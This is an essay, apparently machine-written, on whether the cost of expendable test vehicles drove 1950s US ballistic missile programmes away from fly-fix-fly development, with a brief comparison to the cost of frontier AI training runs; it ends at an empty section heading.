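# Cost per test article and trial-and-error development, in ballistic missiles and frontier AI

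## What is fly-fix-fly, and why would the price of a test vehicle matter to it?

Fly-fix-fly is a way of developing aircraft and rockets by trial and error. Engineers build a vehicle, fly it, find out what failed, repair the design and fly again. American aircraft makers long worked this way. In the 1950s the United States Air Force and its contractors used much of the same approach for long-range ballistic missiles, which are rockets that burn for a few minutes and then coast to a distant target. They lost many of those missiles in tests. By the early 1960s they were putting far more effort into finding faults before launch. A common explanation for this shift is that every flight used up an expensive missile, and the schedule and the test ranges left room for few flights. Developers of artificial intelligence now spend very large sums on training a single model, so the same reasoning would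 predict a similar shift among them.

### The basic terms

A test article is the object that engineers test. In a National Academies glossary, the term refers to the object in a wind tunnel's jet of air. A jet engine, a whole missile or a trained AI model can also be a test article. Some test articles survive the test and some don't, and the argument about cost depends on whether they do.

Jones (1987), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of System Safety*, summarizes fly-fix-fly as "build it and fly it, if it doesn't work, fix it", and then try again. After an accident, investigators looked for the cause. If the problem was serious and could recur, the maker modified the design, which was costly and could take several years. Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, is an example. According to Johnson (2002), in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*, the first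 two Atlas flights, in mid-1957, ended in engine failures and the third succeeded. That first series ended with three successes and five failures.

Prior analysis uses reasoning, calculation or simulation to find faults before anyone runs the full system. *The State of the Science of System Safety* (Banas, 1977) describes a case from the Navy's F-14 fighter. Several weeks before a prototype was due to fire a live missile, a safety engineer at the contractor worked through the planned operation on paper and found that whoever placed one of the fuel vents had assumed the wrong path for the departing missile. The missile's exhaust plume would have ignited the fuel system through the vent and blown up the aircraft. The vent was reliable, easy to maintain and well made, so testing it alone would probably have shown nothing wrong.

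A captive test is a step between analysis and flight. Engineers fire a rocket's engines while a stand holds the vehicle down, so they can watch the propulsion system run and usually still have the missile afterwards. But an Atlas exploded during a captive test on 27 March 1959 and put its stand at Edwards Air Force Base out of commission, according to a Library of Congress photograph caption in *Sample records for captive test stand*. Captive tests also can't reveal every fault. Fuel sloshing in a rocket's emptying tanks and lines causes vibrations called pogo, which Johnson notes engineers could test for only in flight.

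Major General Bernard Schriever, who commanded the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, described the planned order of testing in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Battle for "Space Superiority"* (1957). His contractors were to test components at length, then subsystems, then the whole missile in captive firings, and only then launch. Schriever gave this account in April 1957, before the first Atlas had flown, so his team had planned heavy ground testing before the losses began and never meant to learn from flights alone.

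### Testing with a pilot and without one

A prototype aircraft normally returns from a test flight. In the system Johnson describes, the manufacturer delivered a prototype, and the Air Force's engineers at Wright Field in Ohio typically added the guns and electronics afterwards, since these were only loosely connected to how the airframe flew. The engineers could then redesign the aircraft using evidence from real hardware. Military crews tested a preproduction model next, before the Air Force ordered aircraft in quantity. Detailed planning mattered less because the design could be changed along the way.

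The Air Force's aircraft also had people on board who could notice faults. Under its "unsatisfactory report system", test pilots, crew members and mechanics reported whatever went wrong, and Wright Field engineers analysed the reports and chose a fix. A pilot who notices that a control is stiff can land and tell someone. The engineers then learn about the fault before it has destroyed anything, and they still have the aircraft to inspect.

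A missile carried no pilot to report on the flight, and it flew only once. A pilot would have been of little use anyway, because by Johnson's figures, instabilities in a rocket engine's combustion develop in tens of milliseconds and an explosion follows within half a second. Engineers relied on telemetry, the sensor readings that a missile transmits to the ground by radio. This worked only if the transmitting equipment survived the vibration of the launch. Telemetry capacity was scarce, so engineers had to decide before each flight who would get which readings. A fault in a place where nobody had thought to put a sensor could leave very little trace.

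In April 1960 Brigadier General Charles Terhune, who had been Schriever's technical director, wrote that an aircraft's shortcomings emerged over many flights, and that crews had every reason to fix them because they wanted to stay alive. He saw no such motive with missiles, and even saw "a tendency to leave it alone so it won't blow up".

Every test flight destroyed the missile, even when it succeeded, so engineers had to fly and fix across a series of vehicles. They fired one missile, worked out what had failed, and put the repair into the missiles still on the production line. Fifty flights therefore needed fifty missiles, whereas one or two prototypes might be enough for fifty flights of an aircraft. The unit price matters because each further test costs another missile on top of all the preparation, while an aircraft that has landed safely can fly again for the cost of fuel, crew time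 and upkeep.

Johnson reports that Ramo-Wooldridge, which handled systems engineering for Schriever, could not hope to prove each subsystem's reliability statistically from so few flights. Its engineers therefore decided to check all components and subsystems thoroughly before assembly, and to keep flights for what only flights could show, above all how the subsystems affected one another. The earliest flights were to carry just the airframe, engines and autopilot. After each success the engineers would add more, until a complete missile flew with its warhead.

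### The claim about cost

The usual explanation is that three pressures together made it impractical to learn by losing vehicles. Each missile was expensive to build. The schedule was also tight. Schriever wrote in Air University Quarterly Review (1957) that a weapon normally took about seven years to go from idea to service, with study, development, testing and production done in sequence, and that his programme overlapped these stages to save time. Finally, there were few places to fly. A full-distance test needed what Schriever, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described as thousands of miles of instrumented range.

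Besides limiting the number of flights, the hurry led the Air Force to overlap stages of the program, a practice it called concurrency. A fault found in flight could therefore also be present in the factory tooling, missiles already built, ground equipment and crew training. Johnson describes contractors throwing out tooling and the Air Force building and rebuilding bases. Finding such a fault in flight would have been expensive even if the missile had cost nothing.

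The F-14 shows how the price of a vehicle affects the choice. Banas estimates that the contractor's safety engineers spent 14 person-years, or $560,000 with overheads, on finding 133 serious hazards, including the fuel vent. The aircraft cost about $14 million. Leaving the pilot's life aside, the effort pays for itself if it removes a one-in-25 chance of losing a single aircraft. Had the F-14 cost $500,000, the effort would not have paid for itself even if it were certain to save one. A high price therefore strengthens the case for analysis, but it may not settle the decision, and "cost was the reason" can mean at least three things.

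On one reading, cost forced developers to give up fly-fix-fly because they would otherwise have run out of money, missiles or range time. Cost was a forcing condition, a circumstance that leaves developers no practical alternative to changing their method. If this reading is right, we would expect developers with cheap vehicles to have kept using fly-fix-fly.

A more modest reading is that cost *favoured* the change. On this reading, developers could have kept losing missiles, but they learned more per dollar from analysis and ground tests, and they may have had other reasons to change. A gradual shift toward those methods, with many flights and failures continuing, would support it.

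Alternatively, missiles may have become more expensive at the same time as methods changed, but something else caused the change, such as the absence of a pilot, the nuclear warhead, or the need for a weapon that works the first time anyone uses it. In that case, developers should have changed their methods even where vehicles were cheap.

Historians do not always distinguish between cost forcing a choice and cost favouring it. In a single passage, Johnson writes that engineers needed to minimise flight tests because each one destroyed a missile, which sounds like force, and that the high cost of flights made simulation "a cost-effective option", which sounds like favour. He also writes that Schriever "could and did shrug off cost factors", which is hard to reconcile with the view that money left the programme no choice.

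Jones goes further and denies that the military first required system safety to save money on crashed aircraft. System safety is the engineering discipline that looks for hazards throughout a weapon's life, starting at the design stage. In her account, the military required it because unmanned missiles had no pilot to rescue the situation when something broke. This leaves open whether the price of missiles was also a motive.

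According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), rigorous safety engineering arose after the Second World War in several fields at once, including nuclear power, civil aviation, the chemical industry and military missiles. The price of an expendable test article can't explain the whole movement, because a chemical company does not use up a plant each time it runs one. But NASA adds that the fields arrived at very different approaches, so the price of a missile may still have influenced the approach missile developers took.

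### The Air Force handbook's account

The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) states that "'Fly-fix-fly' has been replaced with identify-analyze-control." Under the newer method, engineers identify a hazard while the system is still being designed and analyse how severe and how likely it is. They then control it, preferably by changing the design or, failing that, with safety devices, warnings or special procedures.

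The handbook's reason, given in the sentence just before, is that waiting for accidents to reveal design problems "is not economically, politically, and ethically feasible". Economics is the first of those three grounds, and the handbook's figures for aircraft show why. In the mid-1950s the Air Force had more than 10 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours and lost around $100 million a year. By the late 1980s the rate was below 2, yet the annual loss was approaching $1 billion. If those sums are not adjusted for inflation, it must account for a good part of the rise, but each crash had still become far more expensive.

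This is limited evidence about missiles, for two reasons. First, the Air Force Safety Agency was writing about accidents that kill people or wreck equipment, and largely about aircraft already in service. Developers could adopt identify-analyze-control for those hazards and still fly missiles to find out whether they worked. Second, the agency's handbook traces the dissatisfaction with fly-fix-fly to two 1946 papers, by Amos Wood and William Stieglitz, which called for manufacturers to design safety into aeroplanes from the start. Both men were arguing for analysis more than ten years before the first Atlas flew, and about vehicles that could land. The price of missiles can't have prompted their argument, though it may have strengthened it.

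O'Reilly's textbook chapter *The History of System Safety* describes fly-fix-fly as suited to low, slow aircraft but unacceptable for nuclear weapons and space travel. For nuclear weapons, at least, the price of the test article is not the main concern.

### Training runs

A training run is the computation that turns a large body of data into an AI model. The model is essentially a very long list of numbers, which the run adjusts step by step, often on thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of data, much of it text, and in doing so picks up a broad knowledge of language, facts and computer code. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour and skills, for instance with examples of good answers or a reward signal when it solves a problem correctly. They make many smaller experimental runs along the way.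 The final training run is the full-scale one that produces the model they release.

A final training run is like a missile test in that it can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and if the result disappoints, the developer can't recover the computing time or the months spent. Some problems may also appear only at full scale, much as pogo appeared only in flight. Developers therefore have reason to look for mistakes beforehand, by calculation or by experiments on small models. But a model is more like the aircraft that lands in that developers can still examine it after a bad run. It is a file, so they can copy it, question it as often as they like, and repeat the post-training without paying for the pretraining again.

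## What did it cost to lose a missile, and why could developers not fly more?

The price of a 1950s missile depends heavily on what is included. An operational missile needs a launcher, ground equipment, spare parts and buildings, and official documents often give a single sum for everything. A test flight that goes well uses up only the vehicle, so the price of the vehicle alone matters most for fly-fix-fly development. It is also the hardest price to find.

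### The price of one missile

The online spaceflight catalogue Astronautix gives Atlas a flyaway cost of $1.8 million in 1965 dollars on its page *Atlas A*. Flyaway cost is the cost of building one vehicle, excluding development, which the catalogue puts at $2.23 billion. The $1.8 million covers the whole family from Atlas A to Atlas F, and an early test missile, made in small numbers, probably cost more. The catalogue is also inconsistent in places; the same page mentions eight flight tests of the Atlas A but lists five launches.

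Budget testimony neither confirms nor contradicts the figure. In May 1961 Major General Thomas Gerrity, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile development, asked a House committee for $201.6 million for Atlas for the coming year. More than half of that seems to have been for ground equipment, and Gerrity did not give the cost of one missile (*Missile Procurement, Air Force*, 1961). The Air Force planned on 213 operational Atlases, which would have cost about $380 million at the catalogue's price. The budget for Atlas ground equipment was $606.6 million in the previous year alone.

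The missile accounted for a small part of the cost of the finished weapon. Watters (1959), in *Vulnerability of Atlas Missile Sites*, put the system cost of a squadron of nine Atlases in hardened sites at $144 million, or $16 million per missile. If the catalogue is right, the missile itself made up about a ninth of the $16 million.

Minuteman, the solid-fuelled missile that followed Atlas and Titan, is better documented, though by an interested party. In *A Comparison of the Polaris and Hardened and Dispersed Minuteman Weapons Systems* (1961), the Navy's Special Projects Office argued for buying the Navy's own Polaris missile instead. It priced a Minuteman at $2.203 million, the launch complex at another $1.169 million per missile, and the ground equipment at $1.635 million. It also noted that the Air Force's estimate of Minuteman's unit cost had risen from $1.156 million in October 1959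 to $2.196 million in November 1960, before a complete missile had flown. The Air Force described its figure as the cost of the "weapon system", but the figure nearly equals the Navy's price for the missile alone, so the two may not have been counting the same things.

| What the figure covers | Cost per missile | Dollars or date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, vehicle only | $1.8 million | 1965 dollars | *Atlas A* |
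| Atlas, share of a nine-missile hardened squadron | $16 million | 1959 estimate | Watters |
| Minuteman, missile only | $2.2 million | 1961 estimate | Special Projects Office |
| Minuteman, with launch complex and ground equipment | $5.0 million | 1961 estimate | Special Projects Office |
| Polaris, missile only | $1.1 million | 1961 estimate | Special Projects Office |

Titan I, the Air Force's second intercontinental missile, and Thor, a smaller missile with a range of about 1,500 nautical miles, are harder to price. Gerrity's request of roughly $1.13 billion for Titan combined two versions of the missile, so it gives no unit price for either version. The surviving audit figures for Thor concern the cost of flying the missile more than the cost of building it.

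It is not clear that vehicles became more expensive from one missile to the next. Air Force planners expected Minuteman to be simpler and cheaper than Atlas and Titan, which their memorandum *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958) called "expensive and complex." The vehicle prices in the table suggest a modest rise from Atlas to Minuteman, but one is a figure for a whole family of missiles and the other is a rival's estimate made before the first flight. The cost of the whole weapon seems to have fallen by about two thirds. If rising vehicle prices had driven developers to change their methods, we would expect a clearer trend.

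By Gerrity's count, the Air Force had launched 231 Atlas, Titan, Thor and Minuteman missiles by May 1961, 61 of them for space programmes. If each of the other 170 cost as much as an Atlas, the missiles used up in development cost about $306 million over a little more than four years, or some $70 million a year. Thor probably cost less, since it had one main engine where Atlas had three. By comparison, the Air Force was losing around $100 million a year in aircraft accidents in the mid-1950s.

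The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960) that the Air Force had committed about $7 billion to ballistic missiles by May 1960. On the assumptions above, the test vehicles account for a little over 4 per cent of that total. This estimate is rough and rests on an unconfirmed price, but even at double the price the vehicles would account for less than a tenth of the total.

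### What a flight cost beyond the vehicle

Preparing the missile, launching it and analysing the results added to the cost of a test. Thor's contractor originally estimated that it could launch 47 missiles for $6.5 million, or about $138,000 each. By the end of June 1958 it had spent $9.6 million and launched 16, or $600,000 each, according to GAO. That launch cost was a third of the catalogue price of an Atlas, and it excluded the price of the Thor itself.

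Most of the overrun seems to have been labour. The contractor had expected to spend about 6,000 hours preparing each missile at Cape Canaveral in Florida, but 19 Thors launched in 1958 took an average of 14,300. It had planned for a peak of 200 people there and ended up with 528.

A missile that exploded before it had climbed away could also put the launch stand out of use. The first Thor blew up on its stand on 25 January 1957, and the stand remained empty for about two months. The third Thor also blew up on the stand that spring, which delayed the programme by almost three more months. Four of the first 14 Thors exploded on the stand. The safety officer destroyed the second Thor after 35 seconds of powered flight because the range's tracking equipment gave a faulty reading, so engineers could learn little about the missile from its loss.

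Failures in flight left the launch stand intact but still caused delays. Six of the eight Atlases flown in the first half of 1959 missed most of their objectives. Cleary writes in *The 6555th*, an official history of launches at the Cape, that this delayed Atlas's entry into service by 60 days. Even a successful flight could put a launch site out of use. After a Titan flew from an underground silo at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California on 3 May 1961, the Titan programme director estimated that the silo would need three weeks' work before a second firing.

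That Titan test also shows how engineers could limit what they used up. They wanted to know whether a large liquid-fuelled missile could survive the heat and noise of its own exhaust inside a silo. They needed only the first stage to find out, so they filled the second stage with water and replaced the guidance system with instruments to record the vibration it would have undergone. The director told the committee that there was no need to spend money preparing the second stage for flight.

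A programme could lose a missile and its test site without getting any flight data, as happened twice at Vandenberg in 1960. In March, Johnson reports, an Atlas exploded and destroyed its test facilities. In December, the first Titan I test vehicle there also exploded and destroyed its facilities. Both explosions happened while crews were loading propellant.

Atlas and Titan I burned their fuel with liquid oxygen, which boils away at ordinary temperatures. Crews could not leave a missile filled and waiting, so every launch attempt included the hazard of loading it. The Vandenberg sites were where the Air Force first joined missiles to the ground equipment that combat crews would use, so a programme that lost a site could not simply move the same test to Florida.

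Johnson writes that the explosions helped spur the development of Minuteman, whose solid propellant needs no loading before launch. The Air Force had already approved Minuteman's development in February 1958, so the explosions can only have sped up an existing project.

### How one design fault spread

Concurrency, the overlapping of testing with production and base-building, made every discovery in testing more expensive. The Air Force used it for all its ballistic missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

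A single manufacturer supplied nearly identical turbopumps, the fast-spinning machines that force propellant into a rocket engine, for Atlas, Thor and the Army's comparable missile, Jupiter. GAO found that a fault in these pumps caused the loss of three Atlases, three Thors and two Jupiters between October 1957 and September 1958. The fix included an improved bearing retainer, which was fairly simple to fit to pumps still on the production line. Pumps that had already left the factory were harder to reach because many were inside finished missiles.

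The Army and the Air Force handled the pump failures differently. After losing two Jupiters, the Army postponed its February and April 1958 launches, modified the pumps, and had no more pump failures after it resumed flying in May. The Air Force kept flying. In May it ordered the improved retainer for engines in production but decided against fitting it to missiles already built. It then lost a Thor in August and an Atlas in September to faulty pumps, and only afterwards had all the remaining pumps modified.

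GAO acknowledged that stopping a flight programme for repairs involves "complex judgments", but it thought the Air Force could have avoided both losses without any delay. Gerrity later told the House committee that studying failed tests had definitely prevented repeat failures from the same cause. In this case the engineers knew the cause and had a repair, but the Air Force still flew missiles without it.

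An Air Force survey team reported in September 1958 that engineers had to make each design change on every missile already at the Cape, waiting at the factory, or past the relevant point on the assembly line. If there were eight missiles at the Cape, four at the factory and eight too far down the line, one change meant twenty repairs. The team's records for eight Thors showed an average of 876 jobs on each missile after it arrived in Florida. The project office attributed about three quarters of these jobs to modifications and instrument changes.

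Some Thors reached the Cape as much as six months before launch. The repairs took so long that technicians there also had to make changes based on what other tests had revealed in the meantime. GAO thought the factory could have done this work faster and more cheaply.

Johnson reports that engineers traced a number of test failures to mismatches between a missile's design and the hardware on the pad, because people had altered missiles in a hurry without recording the changes. This undermined the fixing step of fly-fix-fly, since engineers could not be sure which version of the missile had failed.

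Decisions about bases and deployment also came before successful flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964) dates the approval of a second Atlas base, in Wyoming, to 27 May 1957, two weeks before the first Atlas flew. On 12 December 1957, five days before the first successful Atlas flight, the Air Force received orders to field nine Atlas squadrons. The first three missiles of the D series, the version meant for service, all exploded within three minutes of launch between April and June 1959. By then, Cleary writes, the first operational launch complex at Vandenberg was complete or nearly so, and builders were working on others.

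The people building these bases had to follow a design that kept changing. One of them told the construction magazine ENR that a contract for a missile base was "really a permit to negotiate change orders". Crews who had trained on one version of the equipment had to retrain on the next.

Some of the cost came after the weapons were in service. In 1961, when the Air Force was installing successive versions of Atlas, a congressman asked whether it would need more money to make the early squadrons as reliable as the later ones. The Atlas programme officer agreed that it would, if the Air Force decided to make the improvement. The Air Force had not yet decided whether to modify the first Titan I squadron either.

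### Pads, crews and competing programmes

The time needed to prepare and launch missiles probably limited Thor's flight rate more than their cost, which is the usual explanation for why developers could not fly more. The contractor planned to launch 47 Thors between December 1956 and June 1958, about two and a half a month, but launched fewer than one a month. Missiles were available. By December 1958 the Cape had 11 Thors and three stands to launch them from, and GAO found that missiles launched that year had spent an average of 137 days in preparation.

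Atlas had four pads at the Cape, numbered 11 to 14. Cleary lists three Atlas launches there in 1957, 14 in 1958 and 20 in 1959, so each pad averaged about one launch every ten weeks in the busiest year. But Pad 13 hosted launches on 2 August and 18 September 1958, less than seven weeks apart. At that pace, four pads could have handled around 30 launches a year, which suggests that preparing missiles and investigating failures also limited the launch rate.

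More pads would have helped only up to a point, because a long-range flight also needed a safe path and tracking stations along it. Missiles from the Cape flew southeast, away from cities and major shipping lanes, past a chain of islands that served as tracking stations (Spires, 2021, *Assured Access*). Few places in the United States had an ocean and a row of islands in the right direction.

Missile developers also had to share these launch sites. About a quarter of the 231 launches that Gerrity counted were for space programmes, which used the same Atlas and Thor boosters. John Glenn's 1962 orbital flight left from one of the four Atlas pads. In California, the Air Force held the northern part of the Vandenberg site and the Navy the southern part, Point Arguello, as the centre of its Pacific Missile Range. Spires writes that friction between the two services grew when Point Arguello became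 the main launch site for Atlases carrying warning and reconnaissance satellites.

British crews also trained at Vandenberg to launch the Thors that the United States was supplying to the Royal Air Force. From September 1959, one of the base's three Atlas D missiles stood on alert for war.

Strategic Air Command, which would have fired the missiles in a war, wanted to test-launch some from its operational bases. Anderson (1960), in *What Reliability Means to SAC*, told a conference of engineers that the command had not received approval and had to launch from Vandenberg or the Florida range instead. Anderson does not give the reason, but it may be that a missile fired from Wyoming would have had to cross inhabited land to reach any ocean.

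This limited both the number of flights and what they could show. Anderson objected that a missile developed in Florida and demonstrated in California was not necessarily a fair measure of one based in Wyoming, with its own climate, crew, shelter doors and fuelling equipment. The Air Force's figures suggest that his worry was justified. About 70 per cent of the launches Gerrity counted had been complete successes. Lieutenant General Mark Bradley told the same hearing that 50 per cent was about right for missiles at operational sites, because the test launches had benefited from careful conditions and from people who "grew up with" the missile. It was also hard to establish the true success rate with any confidence from so few realistic firings.

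### Flying early to save time

A tight schedule makes each loss more serious, since there is less time to recover from it. Even so, Thor's managers responded to their tight schedule by doing less work on the ground before risking a flight.

In March 1955, nearly two years before the first Thor launch, the head of the Air Force's research and development command wrote that relying mainly on flight tests was inadequate and "extremely expensive", and that the missiles lost through poor preparation could cost far more than a full set of ground-test facilities. His policy, which GAO quotes at length, was that the Air Force could not justify flying expensive missiles until captive tests gave reasonable assurance of success.

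The plan for Thor, written that November, already weakened this. It called for a "maximum risk program", meaning one that accepted likely failures, and possibly a later date for a fully reliable weapon, in return for the earliest possible demonstration flight. Even so, it scheduled the first captive firing for May 1957 and the first flight for two months later.

The two dates then moved in opposite directions. Companies competing for the contract offered earlier first flights, and the Air Force brought the first-flight date forward by seven months, although its evaluators thought the offers were probably too optimistic. One bidder proposed to send each missile through a captive-test site before launch, which the evaluators called "conservative" and out of keeping with a maximum-risk programme.

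Meanwhile the captive-test stand, needed for ground tests that would have protected the missiles, was ten months late. One reason was an argument in 1956 over whether the Air Force or the contractor should pay for $252,530 worth of fixed equipment, about a seventh of the catalogue price of one Atlas. The contractor waited until the dispute was settled to order parts that took months to arrive. To save money, Air Force officials had also decided at the outset to hold back spending on test facilities at the contractor's sites until the lack of them was delaying the work.

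As a result, 14 Thors flew or exploded before a complete missile had undergone a full-length captive firing. Four of the 14 completed their planned powered flight. GAO contrasts this with the Army, which test-fired every Jupiter on a stand before launch. The Army launched eight Jupiters in the same period. Four completed their powered flight, and none of the eight exploded on the pad.

GAO says this appears to show "conclusively" the value of complete captive tests, which is too strong. The Army counted 25 to 30 seconds as a full firing, and all but one of the Thors had also been fired on the launch stand for 5 to 12.5 seconds. The sample is also small enough that if the four pad explosions had been distributed at random among the 22 launches, all four would have been Thors about one time in seven. Still, the one Thor that did not get even the short firing exploded on the pad.

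The hurry also reduced what engineers could learn from the flights. In September 1957, after losing all four Thors it had tried to launch, the programme began a "crash" series to fly the remaining missiles of the first batch as soon as possible. For one of these flights, engineers removed 4,369 pounds from the missile to extend its range, and it travelled 2,400 miles. The demonstration was impressive, but the missile was lighter than the one the Air Force meant to deploy. For the next batches, managers replaced the detailed test objectives with one main objective for each series. Ramo-Wooldridge, the programme's systems engineers, acknowledged in November that the crash schedule might not leave time for all the normal technical aims.

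The programme recognised the cost of lost missiles and accepted it in order to fly sooner. This suggests that, at least for Thor in 1957, cost was one consideration among several and the benefit of an early flight could outweigh it. It counts against the idea that cost was a forcing condition.

### The inquiries of 1960 and 1961

In 1960 the Air Force was telling Congress that its missiles were nearly 80 per cent reliable. Johnson reports that Colonel Ray Soper, one of Schriever's deputies, thought the true figure in April was 56 per cent. In October Strategic Air Command complained that in the year since it received its first Atlases it had had "zero probability" of launching one and hitting a target. The command had its own interest in the matter, since it flew the bombers that missiles might replace, and it recommended a much larger fleet of B-52s.

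Several investigations followed. In November 1960 a board drawn from Strategic Air Command and the Air Force's development and supply commands blamed inadequate testing and training, poor quality control, and poor control over changes to the missiles. It recommended more testing and better procedures, under the name "Golden Ram". After the Titan explosion in December, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates asked for an investigation at the Defense Department level. In May 1961 a further study, by the department's director of research and engineering, criticised the rushed test schedules. A Senate subcommittee that held hearings that spring also found the schedules too optimistic.

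GAO published its audit in December 1960 as well. The Air Force had refused to show GAO's auditors its internal reviews of the programme, so they may have missed reasons for some decisions they criticised. They also conceded that they could not directly attribute the lost Thors to the lack of captive tests.

These investigators mostly blamed haste, and the Air Force's own board wanted more testing. GAO came closest to arguing from the price of missiles, reasoning that captive-test stands delivered on time would in all likelihood have saved more than they cost. But it complained that the Air Force had flown Thor before it was ready, and did not suggest that missiles were too expensive to test in flight.

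## When does a lost vehicle cost more than it teaches?

A single lost missile can reveal a fault, but showing that a missile is reliable takes many more flights, and nearly all of them have to succeed. Developers in the 1950s flew missiles both to find faults and to demonstrate reliability, and the price of a missile affects each purpose differently.

### Proving reliability by flying

Suppose that each flight succeeds with probability R, the missile's reliability, and that the result of one flight has no effect on the next. The chance that n flights all succeed is then Rⁿ. The chance of five successes in a row is about 59 per cent for a missile with a reliability of 0.9, and still about 17 per cent for one with a reliability of 0.7, so five successes are only weak evidence of high reliability.

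To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, engineers need a run of successes so long that a missile no better than R would complete it with a probability of at most 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm and any fraction counts as a whole extra flight. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, calls this the success run theorem. For 90 per cent confidence in a reliability of 0.90, the formula gives 2.303 divided by 0.105, or 21.9, so the missile must fly 22 times without a failure. The table prices each flight at an illustrative $2 million, a little more than the catalogue figure for one Atlas.

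| Reliability to show, at 90 per cent confidence | Flights without a failure | Cost at $2 million a flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 22 | $44 million |
| 0.975 | 91 | $182 million |
| 0.99 | 230 | $460 million |

When reliability is high, the number of flights needed is close to 2.3 divided by the failure rate. Proving a failure rate one-tenth as high therefore requires flying about ten times as many missiles.

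These numbers are minimums. If one flight fails, engineers need 38 flights in all, instead of 22, to show a reliability of 0.90. The missile also has to be much more reliable than the target figure to have a good chance of passing. A missile that is exactly 90 per cent reliable gets through 22 flights without a failure only about one time in ten, and a 95 per cent reliable missile does so about a third of the time.

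This formula is also a problem for fly-fix-fly because it assumes that every flight tests the same design. Engineers who repair the design after a failure have, strictly speaking, a new missile that has never flown. They can reasonably give it some credit for the earlier design's successes, but the formula does not specify how much.

### The Ramo-Wooldridge calculation

Johnson reports that Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers aimed for half the missiles to succeed in wartime conditions, based on what the Air Force wanted. They calculated that this would require a 90 per cent success rate in ideal tests, so each subsystem could fail only 2 to 3 per cent of the time.

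Johnson does not give the number of subsystems, but four would fit. Anderson, speaking for Strategic Air Command in 1960, named propulsion, flight control, guidance and re-entry. If all four must work and they fail independently, the missile's reliability is the product of theirs. With a failure rate of 2.5 per cent each, that is 0.975⁴, or 0.904. It is 0.922 at 2 per cent and 0.885 at 3 per cent.

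According to the table, proving that a subsystem is 97.5 per cent reliable takes 91 flights without a failure. One flight can test all four subsystems, so the total is still 91 if each flight lasts long enough to test them all. If the engine fails soon after launch, for example, the flight provides no data on re-entry.

The Air Force fell far short of this. It launched 37 Atlases from Cape Canaveral from 1957 through 1959, and many of them failed. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since $182 million is less than 3 per cent of the $7 billion the Air Force had committed to ballistic missiles by May 1960. Time was a bigger obstacle, because at the 1959 rate of 20 launches a year, 91 flights would have taken four and a half years, and engineers could not have changed the design during that period.

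Ramo-Wooldridge also probably did not need flights to prove each subsystem. The goal was for the whole missile to be 90 per cent reliable, and a run of 22 successes would have shown that. The subsystem figures were more useful as targets. Johnson writes that the engineers divided the permitted unreliability among the missile's parts and wrote the results into component specifications, which gave contractors something to test against on the ground.

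Some contemporaries doubted that ground tests could do this job. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability*, published in 1954, concludes that no practical test procedure could measure reliability under the many kinds of stress a missile faces at once in flight, though laboratory tests would be feasible if there were only one or two. It recommends estimating reliability from flight results instead, starting with the ratio of successes to flights and giving a range of uncertainty around it.

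A small number of flights leaves a missile's true reliability very uncertain. Anderson told his audience that if five firings out of ten succeed, the true reliability could be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent, with only 80 per cent confidence. Doubling the firings to 20 raises the lower limit to just 34 per cent.

Anderson thought that "spending too little for reliability demonstrations is a false economy", because military planners who are unsure how reliable a missile is must aim more missiles at each target. In one of his examples, planners want a 95 per cent chance of destroying a target, and any warhead that arrives will destroy it. The missile has succeeded in 40 per cent of 20 firings. If planners knew that 40 per cent was the true success rate, they would need six missiles per target. But they can be 90 per cent confident only that the rate is at least 25 per cent, so Anderson has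 them assign ten.

Another 80 firings with the same success rate would raise the lower limit to about one third, and eight missiles per target would then be enough. For 200 targets, a number Anderson used elsewhere in the talk, those 80 firings would reduce the number of missiles needed by 400. His figures were only illustrations, and a real air force would try to fix a missile that failed 60 per cent of the time. Still, a test flight can be worth its price even when it reveals no new fault.

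### The MX missile and the 24 flights

The Air Force was still short of test flights in the 1980s. *The MX Missile Test Program* (Dombey, 1986), written for the Congressional Budget Office, examined how many missiles the Air Force needed to fly to test the MX, an intercontinental missile that carried ten nuclear warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff required 90 per cent confidence that the missile's true reliability was no more than 10 percentage points below its success rate in operational tests. If 25 of 30 flights succeeded (83 per cent), the Air Force had to show with 90 per cent confidence that the true reliability was at least 73 per cent.

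A series of fewer than 22 flights could not meet this standard, even if every flight succeeded. The table also gives 22, because an Air Force that reports 100 per cent success has to demonstrate at least 90 per cent. A series of 22 to 26 flights could meet the standard only if none failed. Dombey assumed that about 90 per cent of flights would succeed and calculated that the Air Force needed at least 36 flights, of which 32 had to succeed.

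The Air Force planned 24 test flights. A missile that was 90 per cent reliable would have only about an 8 per cent chance of completing all of them without a failure. Dombey estimated that even with 36 flights, the risk of missing the standard would be about 30 per cent.

To defend the smaller number, the Air Force used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with a "prior", an estimate made before the tests. Dombey thought the general idea reasonable. Development flights, component tests and engineering estimates all provide information about reliability, and counting them could reduce the number of test flights needed. But the Air Force had based its prior on a mathematical formula instead of any such data. The formula gave heavy weight to reliabilities near 100 per cent, so it assumed much of what the flights were supposed to show. Dombey found no practical justification for it.

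Dombey nevertheless accepted that 24 might be a sensible choice. The Air Force had a limited number of test missiles and wanted to save more of them for later annual flights, which would show whether the missiles were deteriorating with age.

Dombey also describes ballistic missile testing as "in some sense paradoxical". A flight test destroys the missile, so the missiles left in service have never flown. Test results apply to them only if they closely resemble the missiles that flew. The Air Force therefore planned to pick missiles for the annual flights at random from those already in silos.

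The number of flights needed to reach a given level of confidence doesn't depend on how many missiles are in service. When Congress cut the planned MX force from 100 to 50, the test programme stayed the same size. Of the 193 missiles that the Air Force had bought or planned to buy, 143 were for testing. It planned to use nearly three missiles in tests for each one it deployed, which suggests that the price of missiles had not made flight testing unaffordable.

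Some of the early MX flights also followed the fly-fix-fly approach. An extending nozzle on the third stage failed on the first, third and seventh flights, and engineers then modified it, apparently successfully.

### The cost of finding one fault

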